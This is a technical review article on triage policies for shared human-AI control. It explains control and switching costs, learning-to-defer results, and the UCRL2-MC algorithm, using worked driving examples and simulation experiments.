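# Triage policies for shared control: deciding when a human or an AI agent should act, and what control costs do to the decision

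## How control is divided, and what a control cost is

In shared control, a human and an automatic system can both operate the same thing, such as a car, a robot arm, a drone, or a calendar. In one form of it, only one of them acts at a time, and a triage policy is the rule that determines which. At each step, the rule assigns the whole decision to the human or the machine, depending on the situation. The term comes from emergency medicine, where triage sorts patients by urgency.

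The assignment depends partly on how much harm each party's actions would cause. It also depends on control costs, which are penalties for letting a party act, whatever it then does. Designers add them because human attention is scarce, because people often want to stay in charge of their own car, or because the handover itself carries a risk. With the same human and machine, changing the control cost can take the machine from making most of the decisions to making none.

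### Blending and switching

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced the basic distinction between "sharing" control, where a human and a computer work on a task at the same time, and "trading" it, where they work on the task at different times. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) adopt this definition in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. They complain that researchers now use "shared control" for almost any imperfect automation with a person nearby, though much of it is traded control.

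Sharing in the narrow sense usually means blending, where the system computes a weighted average of the human's command and the robot's. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) writes the weight as a coefficient α between 0 and 1, where 0 is full human control and 1 is full robot control. Some cars blend physically, with a steering wheel that pushes gently against the driver's hands, and the car follows the sum of the two forces. Trading, or switching, allows only full human control or full robot control. Automatic emergency braking is an example, since the car brakes just before a crash whatever the driver's foot is doing.

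Researchers study blending more than trading. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) calls blending the dominant approach and credits its flexibility. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues of 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024, counted 32 that blend inputs and 12 that trade control. But blending doesn't suit every decision. If the human steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, the average of the two commands leads straight into it. Other decisions, such as which chess move to make or whether to cancel a meeting, have no midpoint.

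Researchers disagree about whether shared or traded control is safer for drivers, and de Winter and colleagues debate the question among themselves in print. Abbink argues for shared control, in which the wheel pushes gently, because it keeps the driver involved. De Winter replies that it also lets the driver's errors affect the car. Petermeijer, who referees the debate, hypothesizes that traded control suits simple, structured roads, where the car can ask for help well in advance, and that shared control suits messier roads, where the amount of warning is unpredictable. Few experiments have compared the two directly. In one that did, on a test track, the same steering algorithm guided a car uncomfortably close past a parked vehicle. Drivers under traded control took over, which turned the automation off. Drivers under shared control could correct the car without turning the automation off,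 but they had to push against the wheel. They still preferred shared control.

A triage policy switches control between the human and the AI agent and never blends their inputs, so only one of them chooses each action. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes the same setting as mutually exclusive control with explicit handoffs, and gives remote operation of robots and semi-autonomous navigation as typical cases. What counts as a whole action depends on how the task is divided, however. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the car controls the speed while the driver steers.

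### States, policies and charges

A state is everything about the current situation that bears on the decision. For a simulated car, it might be the car's lane and the contents of the next few rows of road. An action is something the human or the machine can do in that state, such as going left, right or straight on. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so the human policy and the machine policy describe how each tends to behave.

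Every action has an environment cost, the harm it does in the task itself. In a driving simulation in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021), moving onto grass costs 2, onto a stone 4, and into a cell with another car 10, while clear road costs nothing. A driver who looks only at the next cell may swerve around a stone into a lane full of cars. The quantity to compare is therefore the expected future cost, which is the sum of all costs from now until the end of the task, averaged over the possible outcomes.

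Straitouri and colleagues put these pieces together in two expressions, one for each party:

$$Q(s,\text{human}) = c_H + \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s)\, q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,\text{machine}) = c_M + \sum_a \pi_M(a \mid s)\, q(s,a)$$

Here π_H(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the human picks action *a* in state *s*, and π_M is the same probability for the machine. *q*(*s*, *a*) is the environment cost of the action plus the expected total of all later charges and costs. The first terms, c_H and c_M, are the control costs. The triage policy gives control to the party with the smaller result. Since *q* includes the future, the policy may give the machine control now only because it would steer the car to a place where the human drives well.

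A switching cost applies only when control is transferred, while a control cost applies at every step that a party stays in control. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) sets one cost for each step of human driving and another for each change of driver. Adding a switching cost means the state must include who acted last, because the cost of the next step depends on it.

All these costs share a scale with the environment cost, and somebody has to choose their values because nothing about the road or the car determines them. If a step of machine control costs 1 and grass costs 2, then two steps of machine driving count as being as bad as one trip onto the grass.

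### From adjustable autonomy to supervised triage

Researchers on software agents encountered this problem early and called it adjustable autonomy, in which an agent varies its own independence and passes some decisions to a person. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) draws on a system in daily use at the researchers' institute in California. Each member of a research group had an agent, called Friday, whose tasks included telling colleagues whether its user would make it to a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but was often away from the screen.

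The first version of Friday learned from users' past answers when to decide for itself and when to ask. If it asked, it waited until the user answered, even while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone, but this caused new errors. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

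The second version scored a decision made at time *t* as its expected quality minus the cost of having waited until *t*. It also compared sequences of transfers, whereas the first version made a single irrevocable handover. For example, the agent could ask the user, wait a while, then take the decision back. Scerri and colleagues showed that the agent should take it back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the gap in quality between the user's decision and its own. For a small meeting when the user was in the office, their model gave an expected utility of 14.8 if Friday decided alone, 41.9 if it asked and later took the decision back, and −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely.

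This scheme gave asking a cost separate from the delay, which is a control cost on the human, and the cost was higher for a message to a phone than for a box on the user's screen. Friday asked in fewer situations when asking had a higher cost or the reply was likely to be slower. As the cost of rescheduling a meeting rose, Friday asked more often at first and then less often. When that cost was low, mistakes did little harm, and when it was very high, leaving the meeting alone was clearly right, so the user's opinion was most useful in between. The agents handled nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and none of the early disasters recurred after the change. The users were the researchers' own group, and there was no control group.

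A second line of work, supervised triage, leaves time out of the problem. A model classifies separate cases, such as X-rays or online posts, and passes some of them to a human expert. This work grew out of the classifier that is allowed to abstain, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. Each abstention costs a constant *c*, and the classifier should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. In Chow's analysis no human takes over the remaining cases, so human accuracy doesn't affect when the classifier should abstain.

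Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, took the human's accuracy into account. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule passes a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. If consulting the expert has a cost, the rule adds that cost to the expert's probability of error before comparing the two. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, limited the share of cases the human can take. They proved that, for any given model, the best triage policy gives a case to the human if the model's expected error exceeds the human's by more than a fixed threshold.

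The rule depends on the difference between the model's and the human's expected error on each case, unlike the more common habit of sending people whatever cases are hard for the model. If the model misreads a blurred X-ray 40% of the time and the radiologist misreads it 45% of the time, the case should stay with the model, even though the model is very unsure. Okati and colleagues add that the estimate of human error must reflect individual experts, who disagree with one another. Averaging their answers first hides that disagreement and makes human judgement look better than any one expert's answer is likely to be.

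### Three decisions

A small example shows what the charges do. A car meets three situations, each of them a one-off decision with no effect on the others. On an ordinary stretch of road the machine drives slightly better. In another place the human tends to overlook a car, and in a third the machine tends to overlook a stone. The expected environment costs are these:

| Decision | Human acts | Machine acts | Saving if the machine acts |
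|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Human overlooks a car | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Machine overlooks a stone | 2 | 5 | −3 |

With no control cost, the machine takes the first two decisions and the human takes the third. The total cost is 1.6 + 3 + 2 = 6.6, which is lower than 14 for the human alone and 9.6 for the machine alone.

Suppose each decision the machine makes now carries a charge of 1. On the ordinary road, the machine's cost rises to 2.6, above the human's 2, so the human drives. In front of the car, the machine still drives because its cost is 4 and the human's is 10. The machine therefore acts only in the dangerous situation, where the human is likely to do serious harm. The total cost is 8 including the charge, of which 7 is environment cost. Returning the ordinary road to the human adds 0.4 to the environment cost. In the driving simulation of Straitouri and colleagues,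 the machine also held control less often with a charge, about 25% of the time with a charge of 1 compared with about 45% in a scenario without one, though the machine's perception also differed between the two scenarios.

The machine keeps a decision as long as the charge is smaller than the saving in the last column of the table. At any charge between 0.4 and 7, it keeps only the overlooked car, and above 7 it never acts. The human handles the stone at every charge.

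Switching control can also have a cost. Suppose each switch costs *x*, on top of the charge of 1, and the human must hold control before the first decision and after the last. Using the machine for the overlooked car then requires one switch to the machine and one back, for a total cost of 8 + 2*x*. Leaving everything to the human costs 14, so the machine acts only if *x* is below 3.

That answer depends on who holds control at the start and at the end. If either party may start and either may finish, and the situations come in the order of the table, then once *x* passes 0.6, having the machine drive the ordinary stretch too saves a switch and lowers the total cost. Once *x* passes 4, the machine should drive the whole way, stone included, for a total of 12.6. A high switching cost favours leaving control with whichever party already has it. Designers who add one hoping to protect the human's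 role should check who is likely to start in control.

### When the best policy can still lose

"Always the human" and "always the machine" are both triage policies. The best triage policy has the lowest charged total of all the policies, including these two, so its total cannot be higher than either of theirs. The same argument holds for long sequences of dependent decisions, with expected future cost in place of the sums above. In the example, the best policy totals 6.6 with no charge, against 9.6 for the better party acting alone, and 8 with a charge of 1, against 12.6. With a charge of 8, the best policy is "always the human", so the two tie at 14.

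The guarantee covers only the total that includes control costs. With the charge of 8, the best triage policy incurs 14 in harm on the road, while the machine alone would have incurred 9.6. The policy is still optimal for its objective, in which the machine alone scores 33.6, but that objective now puts human control above avoiding a collision. That is a mistake only if nobody intended it. A report that a triage policy "outperformed" both parties therefore means little unless readers know whether the score includes control costs.

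The guarantee also applies to the best policy, but an engineer has a learned one. Suppose the recorded drives contain few cars, and the estimate for the human in the second situation is 2 when the true value is 10. With no control cost, the learned policy hands the overlooked car to the human. The true total is then 13.6, which is worse than the machine alone. Such estimates are hard to avoid because, as Okati and colleagues point out, nobody yet knows the right answer when a new case arrives, so a further model has to predict which side of the threshold it falls on.

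Learning can also fail because of the order of training. Mozannar and Sontag construct a case with two groups of data, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can only draw straight boundaries. If the classifier is trained first, on all the data, its boundary is a compromise that fits neither group. If it were trained jointly with the deferral rule, the expert would handle the larger group and the classifier would use its one straight line to fit the smaller.

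The argument also takes the human's behaviour as given. The figure of 2 for the stone describes a person who has been driving all along. Someone who receives control a second before the stone appears may do worse. If that raises the cost from 2 to 6, the policy that looked best with no control cost totals 10.6, and the machine alone would have been the better choice. De Winter and colleagues list reasons to expect something like this. People who supervise automation can lose track of their surroundings or of which mode the system is in, and their skills may decay, though they note that experimental evidence on skill decay is scarce.

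The best direct test in these sources comes from hospital medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own treatment. An AI system offered a prediction for each cause. For one group, it withheld predictions likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. Most simulations of such systems assume that people who get this message decide exactly as they would without an AI.

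On the causes where the AI had bad predictions, clinicians missed 31% of the treatments that patients needed when they worked without it and 42% when it deferred. Their rate of unnecessary treatments hardly changed, at 41% against 40%. Overall accuracy was 62% for clinicians alone, 55% when the AI deferred and 50% when it showed its wrong predictions, though the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction for a disease as a hint that the patient did not have it. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the experienced group also differed in age and profession.

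This finding may not carry over to driving, because the clinicians still saw the AI's other predictions for the same patient, and a driver who has just taken over does not have these. An earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), found that telling people that the AI had deferred changed their accuracy, as did telling them what it had predicted. Choosing a better message improved the joint result of human and AI. So the effect of a handover depends on how the system announces it, and need not be harmful.

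In principle, this can be fixed by recording in the state who held control last and using a human policy that describes how people really behave after a transfer. The best triage policy under that model again cannot do worse on the total cost, including control costs. The data are hard to get, however, because recordings of people driving alone contain no transfers. Someone has to run the human and the AI agent together to learn how people behave after one.

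### A budget is a charge in disguise

A designer can limit how often the human or the machine has control instead of assigning a cost to control, with much the same effect. For example, the machine may act in at most one decision out of three, or the experts may see at most 20% of the cases. Mozannar and Sontag note that one branch of the literature on abstaining classifiers sets a cost for each abstention and another limits how often the classifier may abstain.

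In the three-decision example, a machine with a budget of one decision should take the one with the largest saving, the overlooked car. It makes the same choice under any charge between 0.4 and 7. With a budget of two, it also takes the ordinary road, as it does when the charge is below 0.4. With a budget of zero, it takes no decisions, as it does when the charge is above 7. Ranking the decisions by saving and keeping as many as the budget allows is equivalent to setting a charge and keeping every decision whose saving exceeds it.

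The threshold of Okati and colleagues is this price. Write Δ for the model's expected error minus the human's on a given case, and *b* for the largest share of cases that the human may take. The threshold is the number τ, zero or more, that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tau b + \max(\Delta - \tau,\, 0)\right]$$

where the expectation runs over all cases. A case goes to the human if Δ exceeds τ, in other words if the model's error is greater than the human's error plus τ. A designer with no budget, who charged τ for each human decision, would get the same assignment. If the limit never binds, because the human is better on fewer cases than the limit allows, τ is zero and control is free.

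The formula also works with the parties swapped. With savings of 0.4, 7 and −3 and *b* equal to one third, every τ from 0.4 to 7 gives the same minimum, which matches the range of charges already found. The range is wide because there are only three decisions, and it shrinks towards a single value when there are thousands of cases whose savings differ by small amounts.

Budgets in this sense limit who acts once the system is in use. The budget in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) instead limits how often the learner may consult expensive experts during training.

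A budget and a charge are equivalent only while the mix of situations stays fixed. Suppose the road now has two places where the human overlooks a car. Under a charge of 1, the machine takes both decisions, at an environment cost of 3 each. Under a budget of one decision, it takes the first and leaves the second to the human, at a cost of 10. A charge lets the machine intervene more often as the danger rises, while a budget allows more harm but guarantees how often the machine will intervene.

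## Learning who should drive when neither driver is known in advance

Choosing well between the human and the machine requires knowing how each of them acts in every state and how road conditions change in response. A car manufacturer can't know how each buyer drives, even if it knows how its own machine does. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, by Vahid Balazadeh, Abir De, Adish Singla and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, offers an algorithm that can start without any of this knowledge. It uses a triage policy during a drive, records how the drivers act and how road conditions change, and improves the policy before the next drive. The work first appeared in 2020 as *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, and the journal version followed in 2022.

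### The cost of a drive

The algorithm learns over many episodes, which are separate drives of *L* steps each. At step *t* the car is in state *s*ₜ, party *d*ₜ has control, and that party takes action *a*ₜ. The charged total of a whole drive is

$$c(\tau \mid s_1, d_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \left[ c_e(s_t, a_t) + c_c(d_t) + c_x(d_t, d_{t-1}) \right]$$

Here τ is the trajectory, which is the full record of states, parties and actions, and *d*₀ is the party in control before the first step. The three terms are the environment cost, the control cost of the acting party, and the switching cost, which applies when *d*ₜ differs from *d*ₜ₋₁.

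Because switching has a cost, the best choice of driver depends on who was already driving as well as on the road. Suppose a step of human control costs 0.2, a step of machine control is free, and each switch costs 0.1. If the machine has been driving, a handover to the human adds 0.3, so for that step alone, the handover is worthwhile if the human would save more than 0.3 in environment cost. If the human has been driving, another step of human control costs 0.2 and a switch to the machine costs 0.1, so the human should continue if the saving exceeds 0.1. When the saving is 0.2, whoever was already driving should continue. A policy based only on the road would choose the same driver in both cases and be wrong in one of them. The triage policy therefore chooses the driver based on the pair (*s*ₜ, *d*ₜ₋₁).

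The best choice also depends on how much of the drive is left. Switching drivers on the last step is worthwhile only if the benefit on that step exceeds the cost of switching.

### First who acts, then what happens

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the costs that follow its choices, already has algorithms that could work on these pairs directly. Such an algorithm would treat "give control to the human" as an action and estimate how likely each next state is afterwards. That probability mixes the driver with the road:

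$$P(s' \mid s, d) = \sum_a \pi_d(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The first factor is driver *d*'s policy, and the second is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, whoever takes it. If the car keeps ending up on the grass when the human drives, we can't tell from an estimate of the mixture whether the human steers badly or the road is slippery.

Balazadeh and colleagues split every step into two layers. In the switching layer, the triage policy picks a driver, the system incurs the control and switching costs, and the driver picks an action. In the action layer, the system incurs the environment cost and the car moves to its next state. The driver's identity doesn't affect the second layer, because the same steering action has the same effect whoever takes it.

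This separation lets the algorithm use data that the mixed estimate wastes, because each step adds to one common record of the road, no matter who was driving. If the car gets a new owner, that record stays valid, and the algorithm only has to estimate the new owner's driving from scratch.

### The algorithm

The algorithm is called UCRL2-MC. UCRL2 is a reinforcement learning algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, and MC stands for "multiple confidence sets".

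Before each episode, the algorithm estimates probabilities from its counts. For each state, it has counted how often each driver chose each action, and how often each action led to each next state, regardless of who was driving. If the human has driven in some state 40 times and steered left 10 times, the estimated probability that the human steers left there is a quarter. Where the algorithm has no data, it gives every possibility the same probability.

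Next, it surrounds each estimate with a confidence set, which contains all the probabilities that remain plausible given the data. For driver *d* in state *s*, a set of action probabilities is plausible if its absolute differences from the estimate add up to no more than

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2 \log\left( (k-1)^7 L^7 |S||D|\, 2^{|A|+1} / \delta \right)}{\max\{1, N_k(s,d)\}}}$$

Here *k* is the episode number, and *N*ₖ(*s*, *d*) is how many times driver *d* has acted in state *s*. |*S*|, |*D*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states, drivers and actions, and δ is the risk of error that the designer accepts. The confidence sets for the road have the same form. The count in the denominator matters most, since a hundred times as many observations make the set about ten times narrower. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, and β is larger than 2 when the algorithm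 has seen a driver act in a state at most once, so any way of driving in that state is still plausible.

The algorithm then computes a triage policy by working backwards from the end of the drive:

$$v_t(s,d) = \min_{d'} \Big[ c_c(d') + c_x(d',d) + \min_{\pi} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big( c_e(s,a) + \min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s',d') \Big) \Big]$$

No cost remains after the last step, so *v* is zero there. For each earlier step, *v*ₜ(*s*, *d*) is the lowest expected cost consistent with the data for the rest of the drive, if *d* was last in control. The two inner minimisations run over the confidence sets, and the outer one picks the driver. With exact knowledge of the drivers and the road, the inner minimisations would be unnecessary and the recursion would give the best triage policy.

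The inner minimisations are easy to solve. The algorithm moves β/2 of probability from the highest-cost outcomes to the lowest-cost one. Suppose the human's possible actions have costs of 0, 4 and 10, with estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The estimated cost is 3.2. If β is 0.2, the most favourable plausible probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the cost falls to 2.2.

Finally, the algorithm runs the policy for a whole drive with the real drivers and road, adds the results to its counts, and starts again.

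The algorithm explores because its estimates of every driver are optimistic. When it has little data on a driver in some state, it assumes the driver performs well there, so it tends to give that driver control. This does no harm if the driver is good, and if not, the new data soon correct the estimate. The weakness of this method is that it has to try out drivers where they may do harm. If it has no data on how a machine behaves in heavy traffic, it will put the machine in charge of a car in heavy traffic. The two layers reduce this risk a little, because the algorithm only has to observe what the machine chooses and may already have data from other drivers on where that choice leads. But it still has no rule against experimenting in dangerous situations.

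### How much the learning costs

The usual measure of such an algorithm is its regret, the extra cost it has run up compared with using the best triage policy from the first day. If *C*ₖ is the expected charged total of the policy in episode *k*, and *C*\* is that of the best policy, the regret after *K* episodes, or *T* = *KL* steps, is

$$R(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( C_k - C^* \right)$$

Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

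$$R(T) \le \rho_1 L \sqrt{|A||S||D|\,T \log\frac{|S||D|T}{\delta}} + \rho_2 L |S| \sqrt{|A|\,T \log\frac{|S||A|T}{\delta}}$$

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are constants. The first term comes from learning the drivers and the second from learning the road. Both grow roughly with the square root of *T*, so four times as much driving only doubles the bound, and the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

For a single human and machine, this bound is no better than the one for ordinary UCRL2, which is

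$$R(T) \le \rho L |S| \sqrt{|D|\,T \log\frac{|S||D|T}{\delta}}$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main difference is that |*A*| replaces |*D*| under the root. In the lane-driving experiment below, with two drivers, three actions and about 1,900 states, this makes the new bound about a quarter larger. UCRL2-MC may therefore have higher regret than UCRL2 for one team, as Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge, but a larger upper bound doesn't guarantee higher regret.

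The advantage appears when many cars drive on similar roads. With *N* teams, each a different human with a machine, UCRL2-MC can pool what all the cars learn about the road and keep separate estimates for each driver. Ordinary UCRL2 can't pool anything, because its estimates mix the road with a particular driver. Again without constants and logarithms, the two bounds are

$$\text{UCRL2-MC: } L|S|\sqrt{|A|TN} + NL\sqrt{|A||S||D|T} \qquad \text{UCRL2: } NL|S|\sqrt{|D|T}$$

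Going from one team to ten multiplies the road term by about 3.2, but it multiplies the whole UCRL2 bound by ten. With the numbers from the lane-driving experiment, the UCRL2-MC bound for ten teams is less than half the UCRL2 bound.

These bounds describe how regret grows in the long run and guarantee very little about any realistic amount of driving. The longest lane-driving run has 200,000 steps. The proof scales costs to at most 1 per step, so the regret for that run cannot exceed 200,000, yet the bound, ignoring constants, is over 14 million. A run would need about a billion steps before the bound fell below the maximum possible regret for that run. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the algorithm learns at a useful speed.

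### The lane-driving experiment

The simulated road has three lanes, and the car moves forward one row at each step. The driver can go left, right or straight on. Every cell of the road is clear, grass, a stone or another car, with probabilities that depend on the traffic:

| Traffic | Clear road (cost 0) | Grass (cost 2) | Stone (cost 4) | Car (cost 10) | Average cost of a cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
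| None | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Light | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Heavy | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 2.8 |

The traffic level rarely changes from one row to the next, so a drive of ten steps usually ends at the level where it began. The other cars stand still. The state consists of the traffic level, the cell under the car and the three cells it could enter next.

The researchers trained the machine with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on drives that began with no traffic. It is close to optimal on such roads but had little training with other cars. The simulated human looks at the three cells ahead, misjudges the cost of each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, and moves to the one that seems to have the lowest cost. This human makes many small mistakes on an empty road, picking grass about 24% of the time when the choice is between grass and clear road.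 It makes very few large mistakes in traffic, picking a car about once in 5,000 times when the choice is between a car and clear road.

Balazadeh and colleagues ran the algorithm for 20,000 episodes with one team, starting each episode at a random traffic level. They tried it once with no penalties and once with a penalty of 0.2 for each step of human control, none for machine control, and 0.1 for each switch. In sample drives from around the 5th, 500th and 3,000th episodes, the later policies use the machine on quiet roads and switch to the human as traffic gets heavier.

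Without the charges, the policy switched to the human more often in heavy traffic, which lowered the environment cost. With the charges, the human drove less, but still more in heavy traffic than on empty roads. As in the three-decision example, the party whose control is charged for keeps the decisions where it reduces cost the most, but here that party is the human. Because the experiment adds both charges at once, it can't separate the effect of charging for human control from that of charging for switching.

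The learned policy's regret grew more and more slowly, while the regret of the human alone and the machine alone rose in a straight line. Neither driver changes, so each falls short of the best policy by the same average amount in every episode. This was true with and without charges. The run without charges is more informative about safety because its regret consists only of environment cost. Ordinary UCRL2 did about as well as UCRL2-MC in both runs.

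In a second experiment, ten teams with the same machine but different humans drove for 5,000 episodes each. The humans' misjudgements had standard deviations between 0 and 4. This time UCRL2-MC had much lower regret than UCRL2, as the bounds had suggested.

The finding that humans should take over in heavy traffic depends on how the researchers built the drivers. They did not train the machine in traffic, and they gave the human a kind of error that almost vanishes when the danger is large. A machine well trained in traffic and a human who sometimes fails to notice a car could easily produce the opposite division of labour. The experiment does show that the algorithm can learn which driver is better in which situations without having that information in advance.

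The simulated human also drives as well one step after a handover as ten steps after it, which may not be true of real people. According to a remark in the journal version, the theory still holds if a driver's policy depends on who was in control before, as long as the algorithm keeps separate estimates for a driver who has just taken over. UCRL2-MC learns while the two drivers share the car, so it would collect data on handovers, which recordings of people driving alone lack. However, none of the experiments includes a handover effect, and if the effect lasted several steps, the state would need to include more of the past.

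The journal version also reports tests on RiverSwim, a standard exercise with six states in a row, where the best policy is always to swim right. The teams consist of two programs that swim right with different probabilities, and control and switching costs are zero. UCRL2-MC had lower regret than UCRL2 for every number of teams from 3 to 10, and for 100 teams. With a single team, its performance relative to UCRL2 worsened as the number of possible actions rose from 2 to 16, and improved as the number of agents in the team rose. These results support the mathematics but don't test the effect of control costs. The researchers say that a real application would also have to deal with human reaction times, and that it may sometimes be better to let the person decide when to switch.

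### Managers that charge for changes but not for control

Andrew Fuchs, Andrea Passarella and Marco Conti, at the University of Pisa and Italy's National Research Council, have studied a similar problem with different costs. They train a program, which they call a manager, to observe a human and an AI agent and decide which of them acts. In *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (2023), the manager chooses between two simulated drivers who may fail to see other vehicles because of fog, darkness or a blocked sensor. It favors neither driver and is not penalized for letting either one drive. It is penalized for frequent changes of driver, which the researchers consider tiring and possibly dangerous for the person. In the terms used here, they set a switching cost but no control cost.

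Whether to include a control cost as well as a switching cost matters most when both drivers are equally good. With only a switching cost, a person can be left driving all day. Adding a small control cost for the human would eventually pass the driving to the machine, once the control costs saved exceeded the cost of one switch.

The manager avoided collisions whenever one of the drivers could. Compared with a manager that chose at random, it earned up to 127% more reward in one environment and up to 390% more in another, and prevented up to 26 avoidable collisions. However, a random manager is a weak baseline because it may change drivers every second for no reason.

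Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023) set a control cost in *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*. Their agents cross a grid in moves of one, two or three cells, which cost 1, 4 or 7 points respectively, plus a small time penalty. Over six clear cells to the goal, the slow agent earns 89 points and the fast one 85 if neither makes a mistake. The researchers also tested the reverse, with a cost of 7 per move for the slow agent and 1 for the fast one, which changes their scores on the same six cells to 53 and 97. The trained manager earned more than a random one under both sets of costs, but the researchers did not compare it with either agent working alone.

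The manager in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) chooses a driver far less often. It chooses at the start and again only when the car breaks a constraint, by going too fast or getting too close to another vehicle. In between, it doesn't observe what happens. Its penalties are 5 for a speed violation, 20 for getting too close and 75 for a collision, which it combines into a score at the end of the drive. The penalties for violations apply even if the manager keeps the same driver, so they aren't quite a switching cost.

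Fuchs and colleagues contrast their manager with the two-layer method, which makes a decision at every step and needs a cost for each agent. Their manager requires less information about the drivers, but it acts only after something has gone wrong. They acknowledge that the mistake that causes a collision, such as failing to slow down, usually happens well before it. The constraints therefore have to be strict enough to give the next driver time to recover.

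They tested the manager at a simulated crossroads without traffic lights, where two other cars generally did not try to avoid the team's car. Both drivers on the team were programs that followed the same rules and differed only in what they could see. When one saw everything and the other saw poorly, the manager learned to rely on the first and did about as well as that driver alone. It did better than either driver alone when both had weaknesses. In one such team, the human saw poorly at night outside the headlights, and the AI driver tended to miss cars of a certain colour. The team's rate of safe crossings was over 54% higher than that of the better driver alone for right turns, and over 175% higher for left turns. Compared with a random manager, the gains were over 110% for right turns and 187% for left turns.

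*Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) measures how close such a manager comes to the best possible result. Pairs of agents cross a grid with dangerous cells, and the manager chooses again which agent acts whenever the team gets too close to one of those cells. The score is the number of steps plus the number of interventions. On one of the three grids, every team came within half a point of the optimum. All the agents could reach the goal safely on their own, so the experiment tests efficiency rather than accident prevention.

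The largest gaps were in a maze, where teams of two cautious agents needed 17 steps when 14 would have been enough. Both agents went a long way round a dangerous cell, so the manager could not shorten the route by choosing differently between them. A triage policy can choose only among the actions its drivers would take, and doing better requires changing one of the drivers.

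## Training the machine and the triage policy together

The methods described so far treat both drivers as fixed and learn only when to use each. Straitouri and colleagues also leave the human unchanged, but they train the machine and the triage policy together, so that the machine learns to share the driving with the human. The machine learns first from recordings of the human driving alone, then from drives in which control actually switches between them.

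### Why a machine trained alone is the wrong partner

As in Mozannar and Sontag's example of the straight boundary, a machine that has to do a whole task makes compromises that a machine sharing the task could avoid. Suppose a model must give the same number in every case. The right answer is 0 in half the cases and 10 in the other half, and the penalty is the square of the error. Trained on all the cases, the model answers 5 and is penalised 25 each time. If a human who always recognises a 10 takes over those cases, the model still answers 5 in the rest, so the average penalty over all cases is 12.5. If the model had been trained only on the cases it keeps, it would answer 0 and incur no penalty.

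Okati and colleagues proved a general version of this for one-off predictions. Training adjusts a model until the adjustments that would reduce its error on different cases cancel out, as they do at 5 for the zeros and tens. Suppose the triage policy then gives the human some cases whose adjustments, taken together, point in one direction. The adjustments for the remaining cases must together point in the opposite direction, so moving the model that way reduces its error on the cases it keeps. The model that performs best on its own is therefore not the best one to pair with the human.

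The benefit of training the model and the triage policy together depends on how flexible the model is. A model that could treat every case separately would not have to give up accuracy on some cases to improve it on others, so joint training would have no such compromises to undo. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) argues that training a model to complement the human is worth more when the model comes from a limited class, and proves a bound on the gap between this approach and training that ignores the human.

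In driving, there is another reason to train the two together, even when the machine is very flexible: the best action now depends on who will drive next. Suppose the machine can steer left, at a cost of 1, onto a stretch that costs a further 6 if the machine drives it and nothing if the human does. It can also steer right, at no immediate cost, onto a stretch that costs 3 whoever drives. A machine trained alone steers right, because the total cost is 3 rather than 7. But if the human could drive the next stretch, steering left would cost only 1 in total. If the human would also steer right here, no triage policy can correct the mistake.

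Training the two together is awkward because the best machine depends on which states it will drive in, and the best triage policy depends on how the machine drives. For one-off predictions, Okati and colleagues alternate between the two. They train the model on all the cases, work out which ones the human should take, retrain the model on the rest, and repeat. Under mild conditions, each round lowers the average error. *Joint Training for Selective Prediction* (2024) trains a classifier and its deferral rule at the same time, but only after warming up the classifier and then the deferral rule, which needs the classifier's decisions to learn from.

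### Two options, compared at every step

Straitouri and colleagues build on the options framework, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out in 1999. An option is a behavior that a program can follow for many steps, such as walking to a door. One policy chooses among the options, each option has its own policy for individual actions, and a rule determines when an option ends. Triage has two options, "let the human drive" and "let the machine drive". The triage policy chooses between them again at every step, so neither needs a rule for ending. Training can change how the machine drives, but not how the human drives.

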